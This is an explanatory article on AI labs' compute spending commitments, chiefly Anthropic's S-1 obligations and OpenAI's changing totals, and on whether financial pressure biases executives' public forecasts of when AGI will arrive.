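# AI spending commitments and AI companies' public forecasts

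## What is the suspected link between AI spending and AI forecasts?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, order computing power a year or more before they can use it, so every large order depends on a forecast. Their leaders also predict in public when very capable AI will arrive, and these predictions help justify the orders. The suspicion is that the orders, once signed, also give the companies a reason to predict early success.

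Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, has to commit to computing power well before it uses it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes "a year or two" to build and reserve a data centre. So at the start of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much computing power it wanted in 2027, which meant guessing how good its models would be by then and how many people would pay to use them.

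Amodei did the calculation for Anthropic, which began the year with about $10 billion of annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a yearly rate) and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. A lab that trusted the trend could commit to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. Even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the lab, Amodei said, and no hedge could prevent it. Anthropic therefore bought enough computing power for strong growth, but not enough for two more years of tenfold growth.

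Underestimating demand is also expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which is more than six times the rate in January. When demand exceeds the capacity it has under long-term contracts, Anthropic buys more expensive short-term capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of that short-term capacity at $5.0 billion for one quarter.

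### Computing power and who pays for it

The industry calls computing power "compute" and measures it by the electricity a data centre can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. By September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) put recent deals at about $16 billion a gigawatt. Amodei guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his prices, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

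Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. A commitment is a contractual promise to buy or lease, and the company often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, so its capex leaves out nearly all of its exposure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the two figures, which come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

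By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totalled $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors found $213.8 billion of less firm arrangements, which depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow for termination. Announced plans and targets are not binding. Even a signed contract doesn't mean a data centre is ready to operate, because capacity under contract may not yet have power or permits, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*.

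The capex that Anthropic avoids is borne by hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, which own very large data centres and rent out capacity. They can absorb a mistake with profits from older businesses, whereas a lab has its models and its investors. The two groups overlap, since Google also owns a lab, Google DeepMind. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers all at once. An optimistic forecast from Anthropic can therefore benefit the companies that sell to it as well as Anthropic itself.

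### What a forecast predicts

Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called timelines. The level is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. That definition is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, but there are others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that set the bar at the best human experts in virtually every cognitive task, at the automation of nearly all AI research, or at economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition used. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, AI researchers' median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while their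 median date for an even chance of full automation of labour was 2116.

Amodei's target is a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI that matches the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners and can do digital work through the same interfaces people use. Patel asked him why Anthropic was not buying all the compute it could get if it really expected this within one to three years.

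Amodei answered by separating the forecasts for capability, revenue and demand for compute. He gave roughly even odds that the capability would arrive in one to three years, and at least 95% that it would arrive within ten. He was less sure about revenue because of diffusion, the spread of a capability into paid use across the economy. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the capability, or five at most. Anthropic has to sign contracts based on its forecast of demand for compute, which depends on the other two forecasts and on how much compute the lab reserves for research. A lab can fail even if its capability forecast is almost exactly right. Amodei said that a lab that buys enough compute for a "country of geniuses" in mid-2027 goes bankrupt if the geniuses arrive in mid-2028.

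Patel was not persuaded, and thought such caution suited someone who expects trillions of dollars of value in about ten years. Amodei disagreed and said he found it hard to see how trillions in revenue would not arrive before 2030. The exchange shows why it matters which forecast a leader is making, since some public predictions concern only revenue. In December 2025, for example, Amodei said that Anthropic might well overtake OpenAI in revenue within a year, but gave no date for AGI. He added, in a passage that Fortune (2026) reprinted, that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre.

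### The suspected loop

The hypothesis that spending and forecasts drive each other has four steps.

1. A forecast attracts money. Investors who expect AI to do much of the world's paid work will pay more for a share in a company that might build it. Anthropic puts a capability forecast in front of them directly: on Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan in the S-1 is to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

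2. The money becomes binding orders. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it is available, and some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20 years. Developers can borrow against such contracts, as Global Data Center Hub explain, so a lab's promise to pay becomes somebody else's loan.

3. The company must justify the orders to the next investor. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the S-1, to generate the cash its commitments require. Yet many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. Whoever supplies the next round of money needs some reason to believe that demand will be far larger when the bills arrive.

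4. That need favours early forecasts. A lab with large payments due in 2028 gains little from a prediction that AI will become valuable in 2040. Leaders who foresee success before the payments fall due have an easier case to make, and the money they raise starts the loop again.

The first three steps are ordinary finance for any company that builds ahead of demand. The fourth is the conjecture, and it does not follow automatically from the others. Companies need revenue to pay their bills, and predicting an early date for AGI helps only with investors who think that revenue will come soon after. A company may also lose credibility with those investors if its prediction proves wrong.

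Sarma and colleagues describe a "circularity" in which corporate forecasts and the allocation of capital reinforce each other. They argue that the firms that invest the most are often those with the most aggressive timelines, so their investment is not independent evidence for those timelines. They do not measure how strong the effect is. They also note that forecasts may not be what drives the spending, since a company may spend heavily out of fear that a competitor will reach transformative AI first, whatever date it privately thinks likely.

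Spending commitments could bias a company's forecasts without anyone lying. A leader lies by naming a date that he or she does not believe. Shading is milder, as when a person whose honest central guess is 2032 says 2030, or presents the early end of a range as its middle. With selective emphasis, every statement matches what the speaker believes, but the choice of what to say, how often and to whom creates the bias. In one conversation with Patel, Amodei gave even odds of one to three years, near certainty within ten, and a possible lag of up to five years before the revenue. A company that put the one-to-three-year estimate in every investor presentation and left the possible lag for long podcasts would have said nothing false, but its investors would still expect too much too soon.

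A lab can also make this choice as an organization, by having employees who forecast early dates speak publicly instead of colleagues with much longer timelines. The hypothesis requires only this weakest form of bias, which makes it easier to believe but also harder to detect, because no one has to say anything false.

### Rival explanations

Early forecasts have at least three other explanations, and in none of them does the need for money change what a given person says.

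The simplest explanation is that labs have inside knowledge. They see their models months before the public does, and they know how much of their own research AI is already doing. Sarma and colleagues consider internal records of this kind the most informative data on the question, but the labs keep them private. If the records show rapid progress, a lab's early forecast is simply better informed than forecasts from outside.

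Sincere optimism would mean that AI companies believe their forecasts but have no better information than outsiders. People who work every day on a technology that keeps improving may come to expect too much of it. They also talk mostly to each other, so they can err in the same direction.

Selection can link funding to forecasts without anyone changing their mind. A person who expected AGI in 2100 had little reason to found a company to build it. Among those who did found one, investors may have given the most money to the founders who expected the most from AI. Funding then determines whose forecasts the public hears, but each leader would hold the same view even if the company needed no more money.

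These explanations predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| Explanation | When a leader's forecast moves | How it scores against events | The most telling comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for money | Earlier, as a funding round or large order approaches | Too early, above all in front of investors | The same person's public and private forecasts |
| Inside knowledge | After strong results that outsiders have not yet seen | Better than outsiders' forecasts | Lab and outside forecasts of the same dated milestone |
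| Sincere optimism | With the evidence, from a starting point that is too early | Too early in front of every audience | Forecasts against the leader's own plans and purchases |
| Selection | With the evidence, and no more before a funding round than after it | Too early on average across the leaders who won funding | Forecasts from before the company existed, and those of founders who failed to raise money |

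The timing test is hard to apply because a sensible company raises money just after it has obtained a strong result. If its forecast date for AGI moves earlier before a funding round, the change could reflect the round or the result. The informative cases are those with only one of the two, such as a funding round with no new model behind it. The forecast's definition of AGI also has to stay fixed, or a change in wording will look like a change in the company's expectations.

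Accuracy does not reliably show that a speaker had inside knowledge either, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip makers knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to that rate. Likewise, an early AI forecast may attract enough money to buy the compute that makes it come true. It would then look like inside knowledge even if the speaker had none.

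There are also few AGI forecasts that can be checked so far, because most name distant dates or vague targets. One of the first with a near date came from Anthropic, which told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

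## How much have AI companies promised to spend, and who pays if demand falls short?

Spending is easier to check than forecasts because publicly traded companies have to report it. But the large totals in the news combine money already spent, binding commitments, announced ambitions such as a target for 2030, and guided capex. Guided capex is the amount a company tells investors it expects to spend this year or next, which it can still change.

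### The hyperscalers' totals

By the end of July 2026, the largest technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and expected to add $745 billion in 2026 alone, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). S&P Global Ratings, an agency that grades companies on their ability to repay debt, expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to have combined capex of more than $1.3 trillion in 2027. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the agency also expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning their capex will exceed the cash their businesses bring in. S&P projects no recovery before 2029. Its models generally assume that revenue will accelerate and capex will grow more slowly from 2028, so its assessment of whether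 these companies can repay their lenders relies on a forecast of AI revenue.

By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had disclosed about $3.2 trillion of future leases and purchases, according to Bloomberg's tally of their financial reports. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides the total into $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

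The $3.2 trillion covers more than AI spending. It includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 notes in *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). It leaves out existing debt and leases already running. The total also combines short-term orders with Meta leases that run for 30 years, so comparing it with one year's capex makes little sense.

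Most of this money does not yet appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Under accounting rules, a lease stays off the balance sheet until it starts, and a purchase order usually stays off until the supplier delivers. In August, the Wall Street Journal went through the footnotes of nine companies' filings and found about $3 trillion of such obligations, most of them related to AI. That was about three times the companies' existing leases and long-term borrowing, according to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of the analysis. They had reported about $600 billion of capital spending over the previous year.

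The labs' promises overlap with these totals, so adding their contracts to the hyperscalers' $3.2 trillion would count some of the money twice. When OpenAI promises to pay Oracle for compute, and Oracle orders the chips to provide it, the same project can appear in both companies' commitments. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI compute at face value, including maximum amounts the buyer may never reach. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion.

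### What Anthropic owes and when

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in spending commitments. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic projects that $451.6 billion will come due before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's bill, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. The largest payments are therefore due in roughly the years when Amodei expects AI to become far more capable.

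Anthropic could pay the first year's bill without revenue, but after that it would need customers or more investors. Its share sale in November raised $91.6 billion for the company, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments as non-cancelable, and Anthropic can cancel part of another $218 billion. The non-cancelable total includes agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that set a minimum spend, which Anthropic owes even if it leaves the computers idle (often called "take or pay"). Anthropic can end these three agreements if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, but not because demand is weak. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

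A contract's headline value can be much larger than the amount the buyer must pay. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which could come to $45 billion. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to *meet the father of claude*, on the investment site inter.capital. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about three months' rent at any time, or $3.75 billion.

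Anthropic's customers are far freer to cut their spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. As of June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, Kahn reports, or about 1.2% of the $900.9 billion total. The comparison is a little unfair because many sound businesses have loyal customers without long contracts, though few of them have promised their suppliers so much for so long.

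Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. If these customers later need less AI than they expected, they will bear part of the loss.

Anthropic could also avoid long commitments by renting more compute at short notice. But such compute cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, which helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The other main cause was $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Long contracts make compute cheaper, but the buyer risks paying for compute it won't need.

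### Why OpenAI's total keeps changing

OpenAI has no public filing comparable to Anthropic's, so outsiders rely on statements, leaks and its suppliers' disclosures. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of spending about $1.4 trillion on some 30 gigawatts of capacity, and soon afterwards said the period was eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the bill at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Also in July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a lower projection of $750 billion, and that figure appeared again in December.

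| Date | Amount | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Altman's total for about 30 gigawatts | About eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for compute spending | To 2030 |
| July 2026 (Hess) | $750 billion | Projected compute spending | To 2030 |
| July 2026 (Stan) | $856 billion | Projected compute and infrastructure spending | 2026 to 2030 |
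| November 2026 (AIStockWire) | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts, including maximum amounts | Varies by contract |
| December 2026 (Radar Digital) | $750 billion | Estimated compute commitments | To 2030 |

Much of the drop in OpenAI's plans from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from the shorter period. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, while $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year. On the same basis, $856 billion is about $171 billion a year, almost back to the October 2025 level. This comparison is rough because the July figure includes infrastructure that the February target may have left out.

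Only AIStockWire's figure is a count of signed contracts, and the terms on which OpenAI could leave most of them are not public. That figure is about half of the $1.4 trillion that Altman called commitments a year earlier, which suggests that a good part of his total was still a plan. The $750 billion was described as projected spending in July and as "commitments" by December. OpenAI may have signed contracts for that amount in between, but because the figure is identical, it is more likely that the projection was just relabeled.

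In May, OpenAI projected that it would spend $305 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. By July, the projection had fallen to $278 billion, even though its compute bill was now far above February's target. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. This reduces OpenAI's upfront bill but increases how much the partners could lose if OpenAI can't pay later.

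### Who bears the loss

If a lab signs computing contracts for 2029 and then finds only half the customers it expected, it still owes the money, so its shareholders lose first. The lab could use the spare computers for research, which already took $9.7 billion of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. But that wouldn't pay for them, so the lab would have to raise money from investors who know it missed its forecast.

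If the buyer can't pay, a non-cancelable contract becomes a claim against a company without enough money, and the supplier has to bear the loss or find another tenant. A supplier with many customers can probably rent the capacity to someone else, though at a lower price if the whole market is weak. Oracle is more exposed, because all of the roughly $300 billion of contracts in AIStockWire's count comes from OpenAI. Oracle relies partly on financing from its suppliers and advance payments from customers to lower its own initial costs, 金融界 reports. Some of those suppliers and customers could lose money if OpenAI failed to pay Oracle.

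Data-centre leases can also expose developers' lenders to losses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a twenty-year lease from the developer TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. If a tenant fails, a developer that has borrowed against the rent still owes the loan and is left with a building designed for AI, and its lenders may not be repaid in full.

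Bondholders helped to finance Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, with options to extend the lease to twenty. The initial lease comes to about $12.3 billion. Meta also promised to make up any shortfall to the bondholders if it doesn't stay for the full twenty years, so they are relying on Meta's credit more than on demand for the building. Meta considers such a payment unlikely and so records no liability for it, according to 凤凰网's summary. Meta can leave after four years, but leaving could be very expensive if data centres have become hard to rent by then.

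A separate company can also own the chips. In one deal, a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold certain assets and debts) buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the debt as private credit, which investment funds lend directly rather than through a bank or a public bond market. Augment wrote in *Anthropic's S-1* in June that the planned debt included about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes. If the rent stops and the chips sell for less than the debt, holders of junior notes would normally lose money first.

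Holders of senior notes also have a guarantee from Broadcom, which helps make the chips. It covers $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which had to piece the arrangement together from four other companies' filings. An investor who read only Anthropic's accounts would have trouble seeing who had promised what to whom.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has taken on a similar role for OpenAI. In August it agreed to back the first phase of a data-centre project in Pike County, Ohio, with up to $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), reported from Bloomberg. A chip maker's support makes lenders more willing to finance a lab, which can then buy more chips. But if weak demand for AI forced the chip maker to pay out, its own sales would be falling too. Nvidia and Broadcom are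 rich enough to absorb much of this, but their guarantees would be weakest in an industry-wide slump, when lenders would be most likely to need them.

### One dollar through a circular deal

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Amazon and Anthropic agreed on one in April 2026. Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion in new money, $5 billion immediately and the rest as certain milestones were met. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to inter.capital.

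Amazon receives a stake in Anthropic in return for that investment. If Anthropic spends one dollar of the money on compute from Amazon, the dollar returns to Amazon, and its cloud business records a dollar of revenue. If providing that compute costs Amazon 60 cents, mostly for chips, buildings and electricity, Amazon has in effect exchanged 60 cents of computing time, measured at its own cost, for shares priced at a dollar.

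If Anthropic uses the compute to build something that customers outside the deal buy, their money pays the next bill. If nobody buys it, Amazon's stake loses value and the 60 cents are gone. Amazon's accounts for that year still accurately show the dollar of revenue, but anyone who took it as a sign of outside demand for AI was misled.

Amazon delivers the compute and Anthropic uses it, so such a deal is not a sham. Suppliers in many industries help customers pay for their purchases. Amazon's new investment covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, or a third if Amazon's earlier $8 billion investment is included. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors.

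OpenAI's funding also depends heavily on suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity from Nvidia. Nearly three-quarters of the money therefore came from companies that stood to get some of it back as sales. Their investment is still evidence of confidence in OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence than money from an investor with nothing to sell, who would risk the whole of each dollar rather than the 60 cents Amazon risked in the example above.

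### Electricity and the grid

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. That is roughly 4% to 5% of the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that Amodei gave as the price of a gigawatt of compute. But power plants and transmission lines last for decades, much longer than chips, and other people may still be paying for them after a data centre has closed.

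The simplest commitment is a long contract with a power producer. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, planned to restart. A buyer that needs less electricity than expected can usually sell the surplus, losing the difference between the contract price and the market price. A lab with surplus AI chips may be unable to find a buyer for them.

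Some companies generate power on site because the grid can't supply enough in time. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines next to its data centre in Memphis for this reason. The company pays for this equipment, although its neighbours are exposed to the pollution. If the data centre closes, turbines without a grid connection have no other local customer, so the owner has to move or sell them.

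Ordinary households can end up paying for grid upgrades. When a utility builds lines, substations or power plants for a data centre, it normally recovers the cost through electricity bills over many years. If the data centre closes early or never reaches its planned size, the utility may ask its other customers to pay the remaining cost. At Hyperion, Meta's initial lease on the data centre lasts four years and its contract with the local utility, Entergy, lasts 15, but the gas plants Entergy is building to supply it could run for 30 years or more. Meta's payments protect other customers for the first 15 years. After that, the protection depends on whether Meta stays or Entergy finds another use for the power.

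Regulators can require data centres to carry more of this risk. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay each month for at least 85% of the electricity they said they would need, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, and a company that abandons its project owes an exit fee. Labs accept much the same take-or-pay terms from cloud companies. The order also makes it expensive for a company to reserve power based on a forecast it doesn't quite believe.

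## How does a forecast of AI progress become an order for computing power?

A lab that signs a take-or-pay contract has to predict when AI will become very capable, estimate how much customers will pay for that capability and how soon, and decide how large a mistake it could survive. Amodei went through these steps in a February 2026 interview that Patel published as *We are near the end of the exponential*.

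### From capability to revenue

Amodei initially put the chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years at 90%, then settled on near certainty. Half of his initial doubt came from events such as an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The other half concerned work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, because he was surest of progress on tasks with verifiable answers. He gave only about even odds that it would arrive in the next one to three years.

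Such odds aren't enough to decide how much compute to buy, because customers take time to adopt even a good product. Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is very easy to set up. Start-ups adopt such tools many months before large companies, where lawyers and security staff must approve the purchase and managers must plan how thousands of developers will use it. Amodei thought even a country of geniuses might multiply revenue by only three to five each year, or perhaps by ten.

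Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. He argued that companies go to great trouble to hire people, whereas an AI could read all of a firm's messages in minutes and the firm could copy a model that had already worked well. Amodei replied that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. The adoption of Claude Code doesn't settle this argument, because Claude Code is a tool for employees and Patel was talking about replacing them.

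### From revenue to an order

In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company models demand from the bottom up, considers a range of outcomes over the next one to two years, and works backwards from those outcomes to decide what compute to buy. Rao calls this range the "cone of uncertainty". The compute has to cover developing new models and employees' own use of Claude, as well as customers' use.

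The cone is wide because small differences in monthly growth compound. Revenue growing by 21% a month rises tenfold in a year, but only fivefold at 14% a month. The table applies this to Amodei's example, which starts from $10 billion of annualised revenue at the beginning of 2026.

| Growth path | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | With a compute bill of $1 trillion a year | With a compute bill of $667 billion a year |
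|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | Breaks even | $333 billion surplus |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion short | $133 billion surplus |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion short | $417 billion short |
| Tenfold growth arrives a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion short | $567 billion short |

The $667 billion bill comes from a second example in the same interview. Amodei imagined a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to train models. The other half serves customers and brings in $150 billion, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. At that ratio of compute to revenue, a lab that expects $1 trillion of revenue needs only $667 billion of compute.

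Amodei's warning that $800 billion in revenue would bankrupt a lab therefore assumes that the lab spends every dollar it expects to earn on compute. A lab with the margins in his second example would survive that shortfall, but not growth of only fivefold or a one-year delay. With the delay, the lab's forecast is nearly right, since revenue reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2028, but the lab first has to find more than $500 billion to get through the year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, after raising $141 billion in total.

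### The newsvendor rule

Ordering computing power based on a forecast is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) gives the usual solution and suggests using it to decide how many servers to allocate to a computing job.

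The solution depends on two costs. Cu is the profit the buyer loses for each unit it is short, and Co is the cost of each unit it doesn't use. An extra unit is worth ordering if the chance of needing it, multiplied by Cu, is greater than the chance of not needing it, multiplied by Co. The best order is therefore the amount that has a probability of Cu/(Cu + Co) of covering demand. If this ratio is 0.9, the buyer should order enough to have a 90% chance of covering demand.

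In Amodei's second example, $50 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute brings in three dollars, so buying a dollar too little costs the lab two dollars of profit, and Cu is 2. An unused dollar of compute costs one dollar, so Co is 1. The ratio Cu/(Cu + Co) is 2/3, which means the lab should buy enough compute to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand.

That calculation treats a dollar lost in a bad year like any other dollar. But a lab that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits and probably its best researchers. If the risk of bankruptcy raises Co to, for example, 4, the ratio falls to 2/6, or 1/3. In practice, Co would rise with the size of the order, because the lab could absorb a small loss but a large one might bankrupt it.

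Suppose a lab forecasts a 40% chance of $100 billion in revenue, a 35% chance of $250 billion and a 25% chance of $1 trillion. With a ratio of 2/3, it buys enough compute to support $250 billion in revenue. With a ratio of 1/3, it buys enough for only $100 billion, although its expected revenue is about $378 billion. It would buy enough for $1 trillion only if Cu were more than three times Co. Two labs with identical forecasts can therefore place very different orders. A lab that follows the 1/3 ratio should expect to run short of compute about two times out of three, even if its forecast is sound.

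### What a lab can do with spare compute

A lab that can resell compute it doesn't need loses only the difference between what it paid and what it gets back. *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel's March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives some prices for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and a customer might have rented one for about $2 an hour in 2024. Two years later, some labs were paying as much as $2.40. A lab that had rented too many H100s at $2 could therefore have resold the extra capacity at a profit. Co would then be zero or less, and only supply and credit would limit how much the lab should buy.

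The price could also have fallen. Dylan Patel said that if newer chips were plentiful, an H100 might rent for $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 a year later. At $1, a lab that had paid $2 an hour would recover half its money. Co would then be 0.5, and with Amodei's margins the lab should buy enough computing power to meet demand in 80% of outcomes.

The resale price depends on why the lab has too much compute. If its customers have left for a rival, the rival probably needs the capacity. If customers everywhere want less AI than expected, every lab will try to sell at the same time. Resale is therefore least useful in an industry-wide slump, when the risk of bankruptcy is highest.

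Using spare compute for research also lowers Co, because better models are worth something, but it does little to prevent bankruptcy. The research also has diminishing returns. Raising the share of compute used for training from 50% to 70% gives the next model 1.4 times as much compute, which Amodei thought would make only a small difference.

In a shortage, the lab can also move some of its research compute to paying customers. This lowers Cu, since being short no longer means losing every sale. But Rao said Anthropic would not go below a minimum amount of compute for model development, even if that made it harder to serve customers.

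### What happened to Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic soon had too little compute. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but Amodei said in May that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion, about three times its January level. Revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year if it tripled every quarter, so the article's title, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is misleading.

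Some subscribers complained about strict usage limits, and others cancelled because of poor performance, which was partly caused by software bugs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warned in January that a shortage of compute could make AI services worse and less reliable. When customers leave for good, Cu, the cost of ordering too little compute, is larger than the profit on a few lost sales.

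This shortage led Anthropic to sign a contract with SpaceX, a competitor, to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis with 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. The contract's 90-day exit clause lets Anthropic leave if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

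In March, Dylan Patel called Anthropic's caution a serious mistake. OpenAI had signed large contracts early, while Anthropic had to use lower-quality suppliers, pay higher prices for late orders or share revenue with cloud companies. But by August, he expected both labs to end the year with more than five gigawatts of computing capacity. On that estimate, Anthropic's caution lost it money and some customers but did not leave it far behind OpenAI.

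Buying $1 trillion of compute would still have been reckless. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, equivalent to about 4.4-fold a year. Another quarter at that rate would bring annualised revenue to about $97 billion, almost exactly matching the tenfold growth Anthropic had planned for. A further year of such growth would bring it to about $430 billion at the end of 2027, less than half the $1 trillion bill.

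The case for larger orders became stronger during the year. In the August interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt of compute, which typically cost $10 million to $15 million. Leaving aside the risk of ruin, these figures give a ratio of 70% to 80%. But Kahn reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it may have to lower its prices. If each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in only two dollars, Cu and Co would be equal and the ratio would fall to one half.

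### What purchases reveal about belief

Patel objected that Anthropic's caution suited longer timelines than Amodei's. He had in mind an interview from two months earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that Amodei had suggested in it that some companies were taking too much risk with their commitments. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could put them to work on AI research. He later said that people had misunderstood him as urging Amodei to gamble, when he meant that Amodei's statements were inconsistent.

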